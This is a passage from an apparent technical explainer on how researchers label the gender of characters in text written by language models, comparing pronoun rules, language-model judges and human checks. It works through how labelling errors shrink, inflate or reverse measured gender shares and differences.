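Their test gives a model a text that makes someone's pronouns clear, such as "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs", and the model continues it. If the first pronoun in the continuation is a different one, the rule counts it as misgendering. The rule relies on the same assumption as labelling a character's gender, that the first pronoun refers to the person of interest, although here the correct answer is known in advance.

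Two of the researchers annotated 2,400 continuations by six models, evenly divided among "he", "she", "they" and "xe". They marked each one as correct, as misgendering, or as having no pronoun for the person. A single wrong pronoun counted as misgendering. Both annotated the same 200 continuations, and their pronoun labels agreed on 96% of them. For many models, the rule agreed with the human labels less often than the two annotators agreed with each other.

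The rule missed misgendering when the first pronoun was correct and a later one was wrong. It also reported misgendering that hadn't occurred when the first pronoun referred to someone else. One continuation about Reign, whose pronoun was "he", moved on to a student called Winter and used "her" for Winter. Some of the agreement is also weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because it came from incoherent continuations that repeated the same phrases.

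The conditions were fairly easy for the rule. The continuations were only 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and in one dataset the researchers left out the prompts that introduced a second person. They also cite an earlier study in which the rule agreed well with human judgments on texts about one person. Longer stories with several characters give the rule more chances to pick the wrong pronoun.

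The paper's best-known figure, 20.2%, is the share of test items on which two automatic ways of testing a model gave conflicting results. One method applies the first-pronoun rule to text that the model writes freely. The other gives the model a fixed sentence with a gap and finds which pronoun makes the whole sentence most probable. Neither involves a human judgment, so 20.2% is not an error rate for the first-pronoun rule. The methods could conflict even if both were free of errors, since "xe" may be the pronoun that makes a prepared sentence most probable even if the model doesn't use it when writing freely.

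### The 2021 check of *BOLD*

*BOLD* includes one of the more detailed human checks of word-based rules, though it is now mainly of historical interest because its texts came from early models such as GPT-2. Dhamala and colleagues had models continue the openings of Wikipedia sentences, for instance about flight nurses or animators. Crowd workers then judged whether each of 1,020 texts about professions conveyed a male, female or neutral gender. At least three workers judged each text, with the name of the profession removed, and the researchers kept only majority labels.

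| Rule | Accuracy | Female texts labelled correctly | Neutral texts labelled correctly | Male texts labelled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 84.71% | 81.7% | 92.5% | 83.3% |
| Weighted average | 88.95% | 92.8% | 78.0% | 91.2% |
| Most gendered word | 91.32% | 97.0% | 76.6% | 93.8% |

The majority rule made the most mistakes, but most of them were gendered texts labelled neutral, and it missed women and men at nearly the same rate. When it assigned a gender, it was right at least 96% of the time. The weighted rules found more of the gendered texts but also assigned a gender to over a fifth of the neutral ones. The researchers report that most of the weighted rules' errors were neutral texts labelled male. The majority rule may therefore be better for measuring the share of women among gendered texts, despite being less accurate.

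The accuracy figures don't carry over to the whole collection, because the sample must have contained a much higher share of gendered texts. By a rough calculation from the published rates, only about a fifth of the sample was neutral. In the full set of profession texts, the rules gave a gender to just 6.57%, so nearly all were neutral.

The choice of rule could reverse which gender was labelled more often in the same texts. Among 3,009 continuations about arts and entertainment from the model BERT, the most-gendered-word rule labelled 153 female and 133 male, while the majority rule labelled 68 female and 104 male.

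A weighted rule can also mistake stereotypes for gender because it is designed to use words only indirectly related to gender, which are often stereotypically associated with women or men. Dhamala and colleagues reduced this problem by using word vectors adjusted to remove gender associations from occupations. Other stereotyped words could still decide the label, and the study would then count a stereotype as a female or male character.

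### Pronouns are evidence of gender

Even a rule that always finds the right pronoun can give the wrong gender, because a pronoun isn't the same as a gender. Writers use "they" for non-binary people but also for someone of unknown gender, so counting the characters called "they" doesn't show how many are non-binary.

Other words in a text can suggest a different gender from the pronoun. In one example from Kotek and colleagues, someone remembers a favourite teacher, Miss Wren, and uses "they" for her or them throughout. Readers could take Miss Wren for a woman, because of the title, or for a non-binary person. The writer had instructions to combine a feminine title with "they", so no further fact about Miss Wren would settle which reading is right. Subramonian and colleagues included a person named Elizabeth whose pronouns were "he/him/his", and some models wrote that Elizabeth was a girl.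 A pronoun rule would miss the word "girl" unless its list included nouns, as the list in *BOLD* does.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by reporting the pronouns they counted. The claim "the model used 'she' for 21% of the engineers" requires only that pronouns be linked to the right characters, while "21% of the engineers were women" also depends on how readers would understand those pronouns alongside the rest of the text.

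### Languages where pronouns don't help

Counting gendered pronouns doesn't work in Persian because its pronouns are gender-neutral, which is why Kalhor and Bahrak relied on names for their Persian prompts. Bengali, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Turkish also have gender-neutral pronouns.

Translating such texts into English and counting the pronouns there would be a mistake, because the labels would reflect the translator's bias as well as that of the model that wrote the story. The translator has to choose English pronouns, and Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, found that ChatGPT's choices followed gender stereotypes about occupations.

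Some gendered pronouns in French don't show the gender of the person they refer to. "Sa voiture" can mean "his car" or "her car", because the possessive agrees with "voiture". But French adjectives and past participles often reveal a gender that English would leave open, even when the speaker says "je" ("I").

Ducel, Névéol and Fort (2024), in *Évaluation automatique des biais de genre dans des modèles de langue auto-régressifs*, used this to label first-person cover letters, which would defeat an English pronoun rule. (Their English-language journal article is *You'll be a nurse, my son!* (2024).) In one letter, the applicant has worked as a "coiffeuse" (a female hairdresser) and is "organisée" and "motivée", all feminine forms. Their program works in four steps:

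1. Find the words that are grammatically connected to "je" or another first-person word.
2. Keep the adjectives and participles that describe the applicant, and the nouns that appear on a list of 7,230 words for people. "Boulanger" (baker) counts, but "table" doesn't.
3. If a word has the same form for women and men, count it only when a gendered article comes before it.
4. Label the letter with the gender of most of the remaining words. A tie is "ambiguous", and a letter with no such words is "neutral".

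One of the researchers labelled 600 letters by hand, and the program's label matched in 92.8% of them. The program does well for first-person text because it checks whom a word describes before counting it. When the prompts specified no gender, the program labelled 42.1% of the letters masculine, 20.1% feminine, 35% neutral and 2.8% ambiguous.

The masculine labels are harder to interpret than the feminine ones because French speakers also use masculine forms as a supposedly neutral default. *Prompting LLM with gender-inclusive language* notes that experiments show this use leads readers to biased interpretations. A woman may call herself "ingénieur", the masculine word for an engineer, but a man is very unlikely to use the feminine "ingénieure" for himself.

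This affects a second experiment by Ducel and colleagues, in which the prompt stated the applicant's gender. The program labeled 13.6% of the letters masculine when the prompt used the feminine "diplômée" ("graduate"), but only 7.9% feminine when it used the masculine "diplômé". The researchers treat both as misgendering by the model. However, some of the letters labeled masculine may be about women who use a masculine job title, and the program can't distinguish these from letters that present the applicant as a man.

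## Do language models label gender in text more accurately than pronoun rules?

Language models label gender more accurately than pronoun rules in short English stories. Che and colleagues compared both kinds of labeller with human readers on 200 stories. The language model labelled 98.5% of them correctly, and a pronoun rule 91.0%. A language model can often work out whom a pronoun refers to, and it can use names, titles and descriptions when a story has no gendered pronoun. But where a pronoun rule would return no label, a language model can guess, and may do so from the character's job.

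### How a model judge reaches a label

Researchers often use the term "judge" for a language model that labels texts. Gadhia and colleagues gave their judge a story and asked whether the worker in it was male, female or of unstated gender. They told it to "use any cue", including names and pronouns, and to answer in one word. A judge with this instruction can label a character from a first name alone, so it can make the same mistakes as a tool that infers gender from names.

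Their judge, flan-t5-xl, didn't actually write an answer. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the researchers compared the probabilities for the first tokens of "male", "female" and "none":

score for female = p(female) / (p(female) + p(male) + p(none))

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "female", 0.12 to "male" and 0.08 to "none", with the rest going to other words. Dividing each by their total gives scores of 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16. The label is "female", the same as it would be if the score were 0.99. A researcher who keeps the scores can find the stories where they were close and read them.

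Che and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the judge. Software restricted its answers to a form with fields for the protagonist, the protagonist's gender and the pronouns in the story. The gender field allowed "non-binary" and "unclear" as well as female and male.

The list of allowed answers can affect whether a model guesses gender. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", and asked whether the person behind each one was male or female. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 chose a gender almost every time. GPT-5 nearly always declined, although the instruction didn't offer that option. *DAIQ* then instructed the models to answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues, and not to rely on stereotypes. The gender guesses almost disappeared. Because both changes were made at once, the result doesn't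 show which mattered more.

Models that label pictures behave similarly. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that most of the models it tested avoided gender almost entirely when free to describe an ambiguous image in their own words. When asked to guess male or female, all four called the hairdresser male in 88% to 97% of the images.

### Checks against human readers

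Che and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human labels on 300 stories. Two of the researchers had labelled these stories by hand and agreed on 94% of them. Neither had seen the automatic labels or knew which model had written each story. The first 200 stories came in equal numbers from eight combinations of model and generation method. The other 100 were stories on which the judge and the pronoun rule had disagreed.

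| Stories | Judge correct | Pronoun rule correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 from all eight combinations | 98.5% | 91.0% |
| 100 with disputed labels | 72% | 23% |

The judge mislabeled three of the 200 stories, and in each it labeled a non-binary protagonist "unclear". If the sample had only a few non-binary protagonists, the judge may have mislabeled a large share of them, so its overall accuracy of 98.5% is little evidence of how well it labels this group.

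The judge was wrong 28 times on the disputed stories. In 22 of these it answered "unclear" although the readers had settled on a gender, and in one it gave the opposite gender. The judge's errors therefore mostly remove stories from the counts of women and men, while the rule can move a story from one count to the other because it counts other characters' pronouns.

The researchers chose the disputed stories because the two labels conflicted, so at most one label could be right for each story. Even a fairly good labeller will score badly on stories where it disagrees with a better one, so the figures for these stories don't estimate overall accuracy.

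About 7% of all the stories had disputed labels. In a collection of 1,000 stories, 70 would be disputed, and at the rates in the table the judge would label about 50 of them correctly and the rule about 16. If both were also right about the other 930, their overall accuracy would be 98.0% and 94.6%. The rule can therefore be right about only 23% of disputed stories and still label the great majority of all stories correctly. Its measured accuracy on the 200 stories was somewhat lower, at 91.0%, but that sample is small, and the disputed stories all came from one of the two models, LLaDA.

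These stories were only about 80 words long, so the comparison doesn't show how well the two methods work on longer stories with more characters. Qwen2.5-32B is also an older model, and current ones probably follow pronouns at least as well.

### Checks against a stated gender

Labeling thousands of texts by hand is slow, so Gadhia and colleagues used the gender stated in the prompt as the reference label. The language model's label matched it in 90.5% of 9,600 narratives. The researchers rejected pronoun counting, which could have matched it in at most 84.1%, because the other 15.9% were first-person texts without gendered pronouns.

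Some of that lead may come from lucky guesses. The judge answered "none" for only 4.0% of the narratives, so at least 11.9% of them (about 1,140 texts) must have had no gendered pronoun but still received a female or male label. Some of these texts probably had a name or a phrase such as "as a woman in this trade". In the others the judge could only guess, and about half of random guesses would match the gender in the prompt, because half of the prompts specified a woman and half a man.

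A labeller that read every pronoun correctly and tossed a coin for those 1,140 texts would match the prompt in about 90% of the narratives and contradict it in about 6%. Flan-t5-xl matched it in 90.5% and contradicted it in 5.5%. The published totals are therefore consistent with flan-t5-xl doing no better than a coin toss on those texts, though they don't prove it.

A mismatch can also occur because the model that wrote the text didn't follow the stated gender. In the stories Che and colleagues collected, Qwen2.5-7B followed it 99.9% of the time. A base model may do so less reliably, and a quarter of the 9,600 narratives were written by a base model.

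The study needed labels for different narratives, whose prompts did not specify a gender. It is doubtful that the 90.5% figure applies to them.

The stated-gender texts may contain clearer cues. Che and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish stories written to a stated gender from ordinary stories about a protagonist of the same gender. Even with gendered pronouns, titles and nouns removed, it scored about 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The prompts Gadhia and colleagues used also differed in wording. The open prompts asked the model to fill in details such as a name and a gender, which would add cues, but they also asked for a "personal narrative", which could produce more first-person texts.

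The mix of women and men also changes. Half of the carpenters in the check were women, but when the prompt left the gender open, the odds of a female label for a carpenter were only 0.006 times those for an artist. Even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, a female label for a carpenter would be much less likely to be correct with open prompts than in the check.

The most serious limitation is that every narrative in the check had a reference label of female or male. When a text left the worker's gender open, "none" counted as a mismatch and a lucky guess counted as correct. The check therefore can't show how often the judge assigns a gender that the text doesn't support, which is the error that matters most in a study of open prompts.

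### Asking for evidence before a label

One way to limit guessing is to ask the model for evidence and let a simpler program choose the label. In 2023, Shieh and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a now outdated model, to list a character's name and every word the story used for that character. A program deleted any listed word that wasn't in the story and looked up the rest in lists of feminine, masculine and non-binary words. It labeled the character "unsure" if the words came from more than one list and "unspecified" if none matched.

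The researchers tested the model on 4,600 stories they had labelled by hand. For gender references, its precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 92.3%, and its recall (the share of the true references it found) was 80.4%. It often failed to distinguish "they" meaning one character from "they" meaning a group. The researchers trained it further on 150 other hand-labelled stories, chosen with a focus on such cases, and precision rose to 98.0% and recall to 97.0%.

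With this design, a researcher can trace every label to words in the story. The word "nurse" isn't on any of the lists, so a character's job can't produce a female label by itself. The model can still mistakenly attribute to the nurse a "she" that refers to another character. The lists are also flawed because they count every "they" used for a character as non-binary and omit neopronouns, which the instruction asked the model to extract.

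Language models still make mistakes when asked to give evidence for their labels. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), the models had to mark the relevant words before deciding whether a translation was gendered or neutral. GPT-4o correctly labelled about 92% of 1,000 translations with human annotations, and Qwen2.5-72B about 85%. The task was stricter than labelling a protagonist, because a translation counted as neutral only if it left the gender of every person in it open.

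### When the evidence is thin

Suppose a story says only that Robin Hale, a nurse, unlocked the clinic before dawn. If a language model judge often labeled such characters "female", the model that wrote the stories would look more stereotyped than it is.

A direct test would give judges many stories without gender cues, change only the character's job and count the gender labels they assign. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such test on generated stories, so the evidence is indirect.

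In the closest study, *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) had Claude 3.5 Haiku write 201 very short love stories about a nurse. Three models then judged the nurse's gender in the same stories. Claude Opus labelled the nurse female in 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 72% and GPT-5 in 86%. All three labelled the nurse male in 2% or less, so nearly all their disagreement was about whether the nurse was female or the gender was unspecified.

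Nobody labelled the stories by hand, so GPT-5 may have been filling the gaps with a stereotype, or it may have been the most accurate of the three. In one story, Sarah works in intensive care and the text repeatedly calls her "she", but the word "nurse" never appears. Opus and GPT-5 labelled the nurse as a woman, but Gemini answered no. The judges had instructions to answer no when it was unclear whom a description referred to, so Gemini may have answered no because the story never describes a character as a nurse.

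Other stories in the study support this explanation. The gap between the three judges almost closed when every story mentioned a nurse in its opening words, "At the altar, the nurse and". They put the share of female nurses at 92.5%, 92.5% and 90.0%.

Stories that began with "the nurse and his partner" are harder to interpret. Opus still labelled the nurse female in 18% of them, Gemini in 10% and GPT-5 in 6.5%. Rios-Sialer attributes such cases to the writing model, which sometimes made the nurse a woman later in the story. In one story, the groom turns out to be a former patient and the bride "his nurse". Careful readers could disagree about the nurse's gender there. Without such readers' labels, there is no way to tell whether the stereotype is the writing model's or the judge's.

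Other studies show that models have the associations that would lead to such errors. When Kotek and colleagues had two models rewrite texts that had no gender cues, the models added pronouns that followed stereotypes, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", they added "he" more often. When the original text had a gendered pronoun, the models changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time. Most of the models that Panda and colleagues tested also favoured male, and their female guesses clustered around care, teaching and planning.

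Labelling a story with "unclear" as an option is a different task from rewriting a text or guessing who asked a question. The judge in the study by Che and colleagues used that option freely. Across the 300 stories, it gave the opposite gender once, and it could have given a gender where readers saw none in at most five others. That is reassuring for similar stories, but if few of the 300 left the protagonist's gender open, the judge had few chances to assign a gender that wasn't there.

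### Why two judges can agree and both be wrong

Che and colleagues also ran a second judge, Llama-3.3-70B, on the stories with disputed labels. It agreed with the first judge on 61% of them and with the pronoun rule on 32%. This supports the first judge, though less strongly than the human readers did on their sample of 100.

A second judge is more useful if its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, because comparing their labels can't reveal errors they share. Suppose that two judges choose between female and male for each story, and each mislabels 10% of the stories. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the stories and both mislabel only 1%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every story and both mislabel 10%.

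Judges can share mistakes because they were trained on similar texts. Panda and colleagues tested 18 models, including both of the judges that Che and colleagues used. Llama-3.3-70B attributed 105 of the questions to men and 64 to women. Qwen2.5-32B's answers often expressed uncertainty but still followed the same gendered patterns as those of smaller models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models that Kotek and colleagues tested, behaved alike even though they come from different companies. Averaging several judges, as Rios-Sialer did, reduces random mistakes but not shared ones.

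Agreement with a pronoun rule is better evidence, because a program that counts "she" and "he" doesn't rely on stereotypes about nurses. Che and colleagues found that the two methods agreed, on average, on 99.3% of the stories that both labeled female or male. However, the rule gives a female or male label only when a story has gendered pronouns, so this comparison leaves out the stories in which a judge would have to rely on a stereotype.

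## How do label errors change the measured share of female characters?

If a labeller is equally accurate for women and men, its errors pull every measured share towards 50%. A real difference between two occupations or two models then looks smaller than it is. If the labeller is less accurate on one model's stories than on another's, their measured shares of women can differ even when their true shares are the same. Mislabelling 1% of all other characters as members of a small group, such as non-binary characters, can double that group's count.

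### From the true share to the measured share

In the earlier example of 1,000 stories about managers, a labeller with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 reported 260 women instead of 200, or 26% instead of 20%. The general formula is:

measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The first part of the formula counts the women correctly labelled as women, and the second part counts the men wrongly labelled as women. The formula assumes that every character is a woman or a man and receives one of those two labels.

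Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same formula for language models that mark other models' answers as right or wrong. They rearrange it to show the effect of the errors more clearly:

measured share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share

There is one true share at which the two kinds of error cancel out. The labeller overstates any share below this point and understates any share above it:

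break-even share = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the break-even share, at which the two kinds of error cancel out, is 50%. In an example from Lee and colleagues, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7, so the break-even share is 75%. A gender labeller with those rates would overstate the share of women in every occupation where women make up less than 75% of the characters. For example, it would measure a true share of 50% as 60%.

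A labeller's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it overstates or understates the share of women. Suppose that half of the characters are women. One labeller has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and another has the reverse. Both label 87.5% of the characters correctly, but the first labels 57.5% of them as women and the second labels 42.5%.

### Real differences shrink

Suppose a model makes 80% of its nurses and 20% of its engineers women, and the labeller has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 for both occupations. The measured shares are then 74% and 26%, so the difference shrinks from 60 points to 48, an effect called attenuation. Each measured share equals the true share multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.8, plus the false positive rate, here 0.1. The false positive rate cancels when one share is subtracted from the other, so the measured difference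 is 0.8 times the true difference.

Label errors can shrink an odds ratio much more than a difference in percentage points. The true odds that a nurse is a woman are 4 to 1, and for an engineer they are 1 to 4, so the true odds ratio is 16. The ratio calculated from the labels is about 8, half the true value, while the same errors reduce the difference in percentage points by a fifth.

When researchers compare a model's output with labour statistics, label errors affect only the model's number. Suppose 30% of the engineers in a model's text are women, compared with 33% of real engineers. The model's true share is 3 points too low. With the same labeller, the measured share would be 34%, and the model would appear to write slightly too many female engineers.

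Gadhia and colleagues report that their models chose a woman more often than women's share of the US workforce would predict, except in the most male-dominated occupations. Label errors could have contributed to that result in occupations where most of the characters are men. They are a poor explanation for the result in nurses and secretaries, because equal error rates for women and men would have lowered the measured share of women there.

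If a labeller does better than chance, the share of women it measures cannot be lower than the proportion of men it mislabels as women. A very low measured share therefore means that it mislabels few men. In that study, the odds of a female label were 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. Even if 90% of the artists had a female label, only about 5% of the carpenters would have had one, so the labeller can have mislabelled at most about 5% of the male carpenters.

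Che and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the share of women among managers implied by the model LLaDA's own probabilities (66%) and the share measured in its stories (21%). A similar calculation shows that for label errors alone to produce this gap, the labeller would have had to miss more than two thirds of the women, even if it never mistook a man for a woman. Its errors on the hand-labelled stories were far too rare for that, so they could change the size of the gap by a few points but couldn't have created it.

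### Unequal error rates create false gaps

Suppose two models each write about women in half of their stories. On the first model's stories, the labeller has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, so the measured share is 50%, which is correct. On the second model's stories, its specificity is still 0.95 but its sensitivity is only 0.80, so the measured share is 42.5%. The study would find a gap of 7.5 percentage points between two models that write about women equally often.

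The second model might give more of its heroines names like Robin, which a name-based tool can mislabel. It might also surround them with male colleagues, whose pronouns can cause a rule that counts every "he" and "she" to mislabel the heroines. Generating more stories wouldn't help, because a larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

If two models, A and B, write the same true share of women, the false gap is:

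measured share for A − measured share for B = true share × (sensitivity for A − sensitivity for B) + (1 − true share) × (specificity for B − specificity for A)

In an occupation with few women, a difference in specificity matters more than an equal difference in sensitivity. If 10% of the mechanics are women, lowering the specificity from 0.98 to 0.95 for one model adds 2.7 percentage points to that model's measured share of women. Lowering the sensitivity by the same amount would subtract only 0.3 points.

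Label errors can also make a model look more stereotyped than it is if error rates differ between occupations. Suppose half of a model's nurses and half of its engineers are women, but the labeller mislabels men more often among nurses and women more often among engineers. If its sensitivity is 0.98 and its specificity 0.90 for nurses, and the reverse for engineers, the measured female shares are 54% and 46%. Researchers who find a gap therefore can't assume that label errors only made it smaller.

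*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents a case in which unequal errors reversed a real difference. The labels recorded whether answers were correct, not gender, but the same formula applies. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and a third, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was right. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but under the judge's labels it appeared 12.7 points less accurate (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.3 points).

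The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put the wrong model ahead, by 11.5 points.

Good gender labellers are far more accurate than this on short English stories, so their false gaps should be smaller. But it also takes less labelling error to create a small false gap. Fiedler found that Gemma and the other model were only 0.3 points apart on maths questions, and Mistral Large judged both sets of answers moderately well. Gemma still came out 4.6 points behind under Mistral Large's labels, and the confidence interval excluded zero.

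### Small groups can fill up with errors

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 characters a model writes are non-binary, and the labeller finds all 10. If it also mislabels 1% of the other 990 as non-binary, it adds about 10 more. The measured share of non-binary characters is then 2% instead of 1%, even though the labeller labels 99% of characters correctly. About half of the characters it labels non-binary are women or men.

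These errors also make increases look proportionally smaller. If a newer model writes 20 non-binary characters per 1,000 instead of 10, the true number doubles, but the measured number rises only from about 20 to about 30. A model that never writes a non-binary character would appear to write 10 per 1,000. One likely source of these errors is the word "they", which the word lists used by Shieh and colleagues count as non-binary.

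Female characters can also be the small group, as in the animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected. About 100 of the 513 feminine labels were probably wrong, but the program would have to mislabel only about 0.4% of the other stories to produce that many errors.

The program probably didn't produce false feminine labels at the same rate for every model. Mistral Medium wrote 4,200 of the stories, so an error rate of 0.4% would have produced about 18 false feminine labels, but only 9 of its stories had a feminine label. The measured shares ran from 0.2% for Mistral Medium to 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so errors of a few tenths of a point could change the order of models near the bottom. Errors that small don't change the main finding that the models made the animal female less often than people, who did so 13.4% of the time when completing a nearly identical story opening.

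The 2010 United States census had the same problem. It counted 901,997 households of same-sex couples, but O'Connell and Feliz (2011), in *Same-sex Couple Household Statistics from the 2010 Census*, estimated that 28% of these were probably opposite-sex couples, misclassified because someone had ticked the wrong box for one partner's sex or a scanner had misread the form. Among couples recorded as same-sex spouses, the estimate was 62%.

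The errors were rare, but there were about 55 million married opposite-sex couples, so one mistake per 1,000 couples would create 55,000 false same-sex couples. That is more than the estimated number of same-sex marriages that had taken place in the country.

Unequal error rates also distorted comparisons between regions. Forms that census interviewers filled in produced about 10 false same-sex couples per 1,000 opposite-sex couples, compared with about 3 for forms that households mailed back. The interviewers' forms accounted for more of the same-sex couples counted in the South and upper Midwest, so the census overcounted same-sex couples more there. Several southern states that prohibited same-sex marriage appeared to have above-average shares of same-sex spouses.

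### One comparison with three sets of labels

Che and colleagues repeated a comparison using labels from two language model judges and from a pronoun rule. They studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. At each step, a procedure called the sampler decides which words to keep.

LLaDA's default sampler draws a word for every blank and keeps those the model gave the highest probability. If the model gives "he" a higher probability than "she" for a mechanic and the sampler happens to draw "she", it will probably discard that word and draw again later. An alternative sampler chooses which blanks to fill without looking at the words it has drawn, so it is as likely to keep a drawn "she" as a drawn "he". The researchers wanted to know how much more the first kind of sampler exaggerates the model's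 leanings.

The measure is a slope that relates the odds of a female protagonist in the stories to the odds in the model's own probabilities before it writes. A slope of 1 means the stories match those probabilities, while a slope of 2 turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. LLaDA's slope was 1.80 with its default sampler and 1.53 with the alternative. If the model gives a female protagonist a probability of 80%, about 92% and 89% of the stories would have one at these slopes, ignoring a general shift towards men that occurred with both samplers.

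The table gives the difference between the two samplers' slopes, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Source of the labels | LLaDA | Dream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First judge | 0.28 (0.08 to 0.51) | 0.64 (0.26 to 1.29) |
| Second judge | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.42) | 0.64 (0.25 to 1.29) |
| Pronoun rule | 0.15 (−0.04 to 0.38) | 0.61 (0.24 to 1.23) |

The difference between LLaDA's two samplers is about half as large with the pronoun rule's labels as with the first judge's, and the interval includes zero, so the rule's labels alone don't show that one sampler is more stereotyped than the other. The first judge matched human readers more often than the rule did, so its estimate is probably closer to the truth. Che and colleagues suggest that the rule flattens steep slopes because it also counts the pronouns of minor characters.

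Modest errors could have an effect of this size. If a labeller swaps the gender of 5% of the women and 5% of the men, shares of 92% and 89% are measured as about 88% and 85%. The difference in slope, calculated from that one prompt, then falls from 0.27 to about 0.18. The steeper slope shrinks more because it produces shares closer to 0% or 100%, where a few wrong labels change the odds most.

The results for Dream fit this explanation less well. Its slopes were even steeper, at 2.97 and 2.33, so the same 5% of errors would have cut the difference from 0.64 to about 0.2. With the pronoun rule, the difference was still 0.61. The rule may have made fewer mistakes on Dream's stories, perhaps because they had fewer minor characters, but the paper doesn't report the rule's accuracy for each model.

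The evidence that the choice of labels changed the result for LLaDA is only suggestive, because the confidence intervals of the three estimates overlap widely. The estimates all come from the same stories, so the effect of changing the labels could be clearer than the overlap implies, but the paper gives no confidence interval for that effect.

### What one accuracy figure leaves open

Gadhia and colleagues compared four versions of the model OLMo 3, saved at successive points in its training. They report how much the odds of a female label rose relative to the base model:

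| Version of the model | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After training on example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| After further training on preferred answers | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| After further training on tasks with checkable results | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

These intervals don't account for differences in label errors between the versions. The researchers checked the labeller on 9,600 narratives with a stated gender, 2,400 from each version, and it gave the opposite gender in 5.5%, or about 528. If all the opposite-gender labels were in one version's narratives, that version's error rate would be 22% and the other three would have no such errors. The paper doesn't report the errors for each version, or for women and men separately.

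In the most extreme case, those errors could produce odds ratios like the reported ones. Suppose all four versions write about women half of the time, and all 528 errors are cases where the labeller marked a woman in the base model's narratives as a man. The base model would have written 1,200 narratives about women, so the labeller's sensitivity for it would be 0.56. The measured share of women would be 28% for the base model and 50% for every other version. The odds ratio would be about 2.6, which lies inside all three confidence intervals, even though training had not changed the share of women.

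Nothing in the paper suggests that the errors were so lopsided. In the earlier example of two identical models, the labeller's sensitivity fell from 0.95 to 0.80, a large drop, yet the resulting shares of 50% and 42.5% give an odds ratio of only 1.35. The comparison is rough because the reported ratios also adjust for occupation, education and a setting that controls randomness, but an increase after training is probably real.

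Error rates probably still differ between the base model and the other versions, because their prompts differed. The base model continued a text that began "The [occupation] is", while the other versions followed an instruction to write a narrative. Either kind of text could make the worker's gender easier to recognise.

The evidence that the odds rose with every stage of training is much weaker. If the base model's measured share were 50%, odds ratios of 2.77 and 3.14 would correspond to shares of about 73% and 76%. A sensitivity of 0.92 for one version and 0.95 for the next could produce nearly all of that difference. Chance could also produce it, since the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

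## How do label errors change a measured difference between female and male characters?

Label errors unrelated to what a study compares shrink the measured difference between female and male characters, most when one gender is rare. Related errors can also enlarge the difference, reverse it or create one where none exists. A labeller that labels 95% of characters correctly can produce a false gap of ten percentage points.

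### Mixing the two groups

The outcome is the quantity that researchers compare between the groups, such as sentiment or the way a story describes its characters. Finkley and colleagues cite Lucy and Bamman's finding that stories by the early model GPT-3 described feminine characters mainly by their appearance and associated masculine characters with power.

Suppose researchers score the 1,000 stories about managers from 0 to 100 for how much they dwell on the manager's appearance. The 200 stories about women average 62 points and the 800 about men average 50, so the true difference is 12 points. The labeller labels 260 stories female, 180 of them about women and 80 about men. If its mistakes are unrelated to the scores, those 180 stories average 62 and those 80 average 50, so the 260 together average 58.3. The other 740 stories, 720 about men and 20 about women, average 50.3, so the measured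 difference is 8 points.

With W for the true average among women and M for the true average among men, the two measured averages are:

- labelled female: predictive value of "female" × W + (1 − predictive value of "female") × M
- labelled male: predictive value of "male" × M + (1 − predictive value of "male") × W

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

measured difference = true difference × (predictive value of "female" + predictive value of "male" − 1)

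For the managers, the factor in brackets is 0.692 + 0.973 − 1, or 0.665. A factor of 1 means every label is right, while a factor of 0 means the labels contain no information about gender, so the measured difference disappears. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves the same relationship for programs that make decisions about people, when the records of their gender or race contain errors.

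If labeling mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, they can't create a measured difference between female and male characters where none exists. This holds however many labels are wrong, even if one gender is mislabeled more often than the other. Unequal error rates alone can, however, create a false gap between the shares of female and male characters.

Label errors probably made the sentiment difference that Gadhia and colleagues found for their base model, 0.18 standard deviations, a little too small. In their check with stated genders, about 94% of the female and male labels were right. If errors were equally common for women and men, and the labeller was as accurate on the base model's other narratives, the measured difference was about 0.89 times the true one, which would be about 0.20. Correcting for the errors would widen the confidence interval by the same proportion, and it would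 still include zero.

### Why the factor depends on group sizes

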